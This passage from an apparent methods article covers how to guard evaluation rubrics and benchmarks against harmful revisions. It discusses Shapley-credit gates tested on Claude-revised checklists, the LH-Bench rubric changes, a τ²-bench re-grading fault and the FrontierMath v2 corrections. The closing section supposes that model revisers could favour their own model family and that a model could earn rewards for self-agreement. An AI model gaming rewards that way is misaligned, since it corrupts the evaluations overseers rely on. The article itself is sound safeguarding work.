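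This equal split is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. If we add the checks to an empty checklist in random order, the verdict changes to a fail when we add the first of the three, and each is equally likely to be first. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails a particular flawed report, so deleting it would let the report pass.

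In one simulated account, anyone can read a storage container full of payroll files, and access logging is off. Opus had already used labels to revise this account's checklist, which has eight checks. Check 6 tests whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the account. In a later review without labels, Opus called this check vague and replaced it with one that tests only whether any statements about three minor items are accurate.

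The researchers had nine labelled reports for this account. One flawed report covers the payroll files and the logging correctly but omits some access keys that nobody had changed for 400 days, and only check 6 fails it. Another flawed report invents a public container, and check 6 fails it together with four other checks. Check 6 therefore has a credit of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, one unique catch and no blame. The gates treat its deletion as follows:

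| Gate | Rule | Decision on deleting check 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Accept the whole revision only if the labelled reports show a loss of fewer than two correct passes, fewer than two catches, and no catch of an unforeseen omission | Reject, because the report without the keys would pass |
| Provenance | Freeze checks that came from people or labels, and block new checks that fail more than half of the reports | Reject, because check 6 came from labels |
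| Shapley | Block the deletion of a check with a unique catch, any new check with blame, and any rewrite that adds a false fail or loses a unique catch | Reject, but only if the report without the keys has a label |
| Combined | Apply the Shapley rules and the freeze | Reject |

To imitate grading a new report, the researchers produced each report's checklist by running the Shapley gate without that report's label. When they withheld the label of the report without the keys, check 6 had no unique catch, so the gate accepted its deletion and the flawed report passed. A check without a unique catch may still be necessary for flaws that don't appear in the labelled data, and the researchers recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw. They also recommend recalculating the credits after every accepted edit, because if a flawed report fails two checks, either one is safe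 to delete, but deleting both may let the report pass.

The researchers tested the gates on ten series of revisions by Claude models. Five series started from the hand-written checklist, where the risk was that new requirements would fail correct reports. The other five started from the checklist revised with labels, where the risk was that revisions would drop check 6 and its equivalents in other accounts.

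| Gate | Correct reports passed, from the hand-written checklist | Unforeseen omissions caught, from the checklist revised with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 95.8% | 100% |
| No gate | 5.6–72.2% | 8.3–66.7% |
| Regression | 95.8% in four series, 70.8% in one | 100% |
| Provenance | 83.3% in one series | 100% |
| Shapley | 83.3–100% | 25–50% |
| Combined | 91.7–95.8% | 100% |

The figures without a gate cover all 12 accounts, and those with a gate cover the eight that the regression gate had not used. The regression gate let one bad revision through because the revision changed no verdict in the four accounts with calibration labels. The combined gate also failed once, in a case the table doesn't show. Claude Sonnet rewrote the equivalents of check 6 so heavily that the software treated them as new checks, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

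On two public datasets with human labels, the combined gate also did better than no gate. On RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries based on source documents, two rounds of revision without a gate cut the share of faithful responses that passed from 71.4% to 48.2%. The combined gate kept it at 71.4%. On SummEdits, a set of summaries of conversations, the share fell from 78.4% to 58.8% without a gate and to 68.6% with the combined gate. The regression gate gave no protection on SummEdits because it tested each revision on the same summaries from which the checklist's standard was derived, and most of the damage appeared on other summaries. A team should therefore keep some labelled outputs that it uses only to decide whether to accept revisions.

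The evidence is limited. The evaluation used only 24 correct security reports, so each report moves the result by about four percentage points, and all the judges and revisers were Claude models. Using the gates also assumes that the existing standard is right. If people's criteria have drifted since they labelled the outputs, a gate may reject a revision that the team wants. The team then has to relabel the outputs before testing the revision. The freeze should apply only to edits by models, so that people can still change the standard.

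A simpler safeguard is to allow models only to delete or merge checks. This did no harm in the security experiment. On SummEdits, it reduced the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Two rubrics for the same runs

A revision can also replace a whole rubric. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) evaluated agents on long office tasks, including turning designs from the program Figma into working websites. A language model had written eight rubrics for grading how the agents worked. Experts replaced them with four, and three judge models scored the same 92 runs with both sets.

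| Pair of judges | Kappa, old rubrics | Kappa, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The runs were the same, so the better agreement didn't come from easier outputs. Almost all of the improvement was in pairs that included Gemini, since Claude and GPT had already agreed about as well under the old rubrics.

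Gupta and Chandwani attribute the improvement to the experts' knowledge and to criteria that a judge can check in the transcript. For example, with the new rubrics the judge checks whether the agent created a file of colours and fonts before it wrote any components, instead of whether it planned well. But the rubrics' author, number, wording and weights all changed at once, so a language model told to base its rubrics on observable events might have produced the same gain.

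The new rubrics also weight the phases of the work differently. Build verification, which covers testing the website and fixing errors, rose from 8% of the total score to 20%, while inspecting the design and exporting its images and icons fell from 42% to 30%. Applying the old weights to the agents' results under the new rubrics raises each agent's score by about 0.1 points on the five-point scale and leaves their order unchanged. So the old and new overall scores would not be comparable even if the judges scored every phase as before.

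Better agreement between judges doesn't mean that their scores are closer to human opinion. On individual runs, the judges' scores for the agents' working process had a kappa of only 0.06 with a human expert's judgments. A low value is unsurprising because the expert judged the finished websites, not the process. But it leaves consistency between judges as the main evidence for the new rubrics.

Gupta and Chandwani also call the expert rubrics v1.2 in the comparison and v2.1 in the appendix that defines them. The four topics and their weights are the same in both places, but a reader can't tell whether the wording also matches. Publishing a hash of the rubric file with the scores would let readers check.

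### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

τ²-bench has a command for grading stored runs with a newer evaluator. Liu applied four versions of the evaluator to public runs, changing the grading code and the task data separately to see which moved the scores. The results differed greatly between three of the benchmark's domains.

| Domain | What changed | Effect on stored runs | What users learned |
|---|---|---|---|
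| Banking | Fixes to the grading code | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions changed order | A warning and a table of scores before and after |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, in both directions | A list of fixes, but no warning |
| Telecom | The command misread four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | Warnings about single calls, but no error |

In banking, the maintainers had predicted that the fixes would only raise scores, except possibly for one corrected answer-key value. Liu found that no pass became a fail and that all of the score changes came from the grading code. The ranking still changed, with Gemini 3 Flash rising from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The correction was right and well documented, but anyone who had copied the old ranking would need to replace it.

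The airline changes are harder to interpret because they affected verdicts in both directions. One model's score fell by 7 points and another's rose by 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The benchmark's database and policy had not changed, so the old runs could still be graded. But a re-graded file and one that still has its original scores were graded by different standards.

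The telecom case was a fault in the re-grading itself. τ²-bench can run an agent in solo mode, without a simulated customer. The re-grading command detected this mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four files contained a slightly different name, so it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every call to those tools returned a "not found" message, but the command still graded the database, which had never received the calls' changes. One score dropped from 99% to 17%. A file with the expected agent name kept its recorded score, which confirmed the cause. By 3 November 2026, a user had proposed a fix but the maintainers had not adopted it.

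A re-grading script can catch this fault by comparing what the tools return with what they returned in the original run.

```python
def regrade(run, evaluator, limit=0.01):
    replay = evaluator.replay(run.actions)
    assert len(replay.returns) == len(run.returns)
    changed = sum(a != b for a, b in zip(replay.returns, run.returns))
    if changed > limit * len(run.returns):
        raise ValueError(f"{run.id}: {changed} tool results differ")
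    return evaluator.grade(replay)
```

Some differences are legitimate, such as when the team deliberately changed a tool's error messages, but a person should look at them before the new score replaces the old one. It also helps to grade the files with the old evaluator first. If that doesn't reproduce the recorded scores, the script isn't ready to measure the effect of a revision.

Sometimes it is better to stop comparing old results with new ones. When τ²-bench's maintainers released version 2.0.0, they put 1.x and 2.0 results on separate leaderboard tabs and warned that the two are not comparable.

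### The second version of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A notice of 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people still had to check the flags. Epoch AI released a second version a month later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of problems corrected and removed, from which the size of the first version can be calculated.

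| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems are 42% of the original benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. It gives new scores only for Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50% and 38% on those tiers of the original benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

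These scores come from different models, so their difference doesn't measure the effect of the revision, but we can estimate how large that effect could have been. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 by solving 18 of the 48 private problems. In the best case, it had failed all seven problems that Epoch AI removed, and it would have kept its 18 and gained all 12 corrected problems, for a score of 30 out of 41, or 73%. The revision alone could have added up to about 35 points. Fable 5 would still have been 15 points ahead.

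Scoring the same outputs with both the original and revised versions would have shown how much the revision contributed to the change in scores. Publishing both scores for a few models takes little work if only the answers changed, and readers could use them to judge older results that nobody will re-grade.

### When the models have to run again

Re-grading works only if the stored output is still an answer to the current task. A new answer key, tolerance or hidden test affects only the grading. But if the team changes the task text, the tools, the policy or the starting data, the models have to run again.

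When a task description and its test disagree, the team can often fix the fault by changing either one. In the OpenLibrary task mentioned earlier, the description specified one space and the hidden test required two. If the team corrects the test, it can re-grade the stored programs. If it corrects the description instead, it needs new runs, because re-grading the old programs would penalise models for following the original description. When both repairs are reasonable, correcting the test avoids new runs and keeps results from retired models usable.

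Each entry in the changelog should therefore record whether the task or only its grading changed. Epoch AI reports how many FrontierMath problems it corrected but doesn't say how many of the corrections were to answers and how many to problem statements. Models submit their answers as short Python functions, so a stored answer is easy to check against a new expected value. But if the problem itself has changed, the stored function answers the old version.

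After changing the text of a few tasks, a team can rerun only those tasks and combine the new outputs with stored outputs for the rest. However, the provider or the harness may have changed in the meantime, so the team should also rerun a random sample of the unchanged tasks. If the model's score on that sample differs from its old score by more than chance would explain, the team shouldn't average the old and new results together.

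If a model is no longer available, the team can compare it with newer models only on the unchanged tasks. Of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, 203 remain unchanged. A score near 50% on that many problems has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the comparison would detect only fairly large differences. The unchanged problems may also be easier or harder than the rest, because errors are unlikely to be spread at random. The team should therefore report the result separately, not as the model's score on the new version.

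### Revising only where a favoured model fails

Correct repairs can still bias a comparison if they are found by checking only one model's failures. Suppose models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 tasks, and the grader wrongly rejects 40 correct answers from each, so both score 66%. In 20 tasks the grader rejects correct answers from both models, in another 20 it rejects only A's, and in another 20 only B's. A's developer reads all of A's failures and repairs the grading of the 40 faulty tasks. A now scores 70%, but B scores 68% because the grader still rejects its correct answers in the 20 tasks where only B was affected.

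This can happen without bad faith. Developers read their own model's failures to improve the model, and they report the benchmark errors they find. Some developers can also see more of a benchmark than others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, so it is better placed than its competitors to notice errors that lower its models' scores.

A reviewer who approves repairs blind sees only the proposed repairs and can't tell which errors nobody looked for, so the team also needs a neutral way to choose what to examine. It can check every task, draw tasks at random, or read the same number of passes and fails from each model. If a developer reports an error, the team should search for the same kind of error in all tasks and all models' outputs before it releases the repair.

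Language models that revise rubrics may introduce a similar bias. In the security experiment, each reviser moved the checklist towards its own idea of a good report, and outputs from its own model family may fit that idea better. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* raises this risk for rubrics used in training, where a model could earn rewards for agreeing with its own family instead of doing the task well. The experiments didn't measure whether revisions favour the reviser's family, but a team can check by comparing the changed verdicts across model families. If most of the changes turn one family's fails into passes, the team should look for the same errors in the other models' fails before using the new version.
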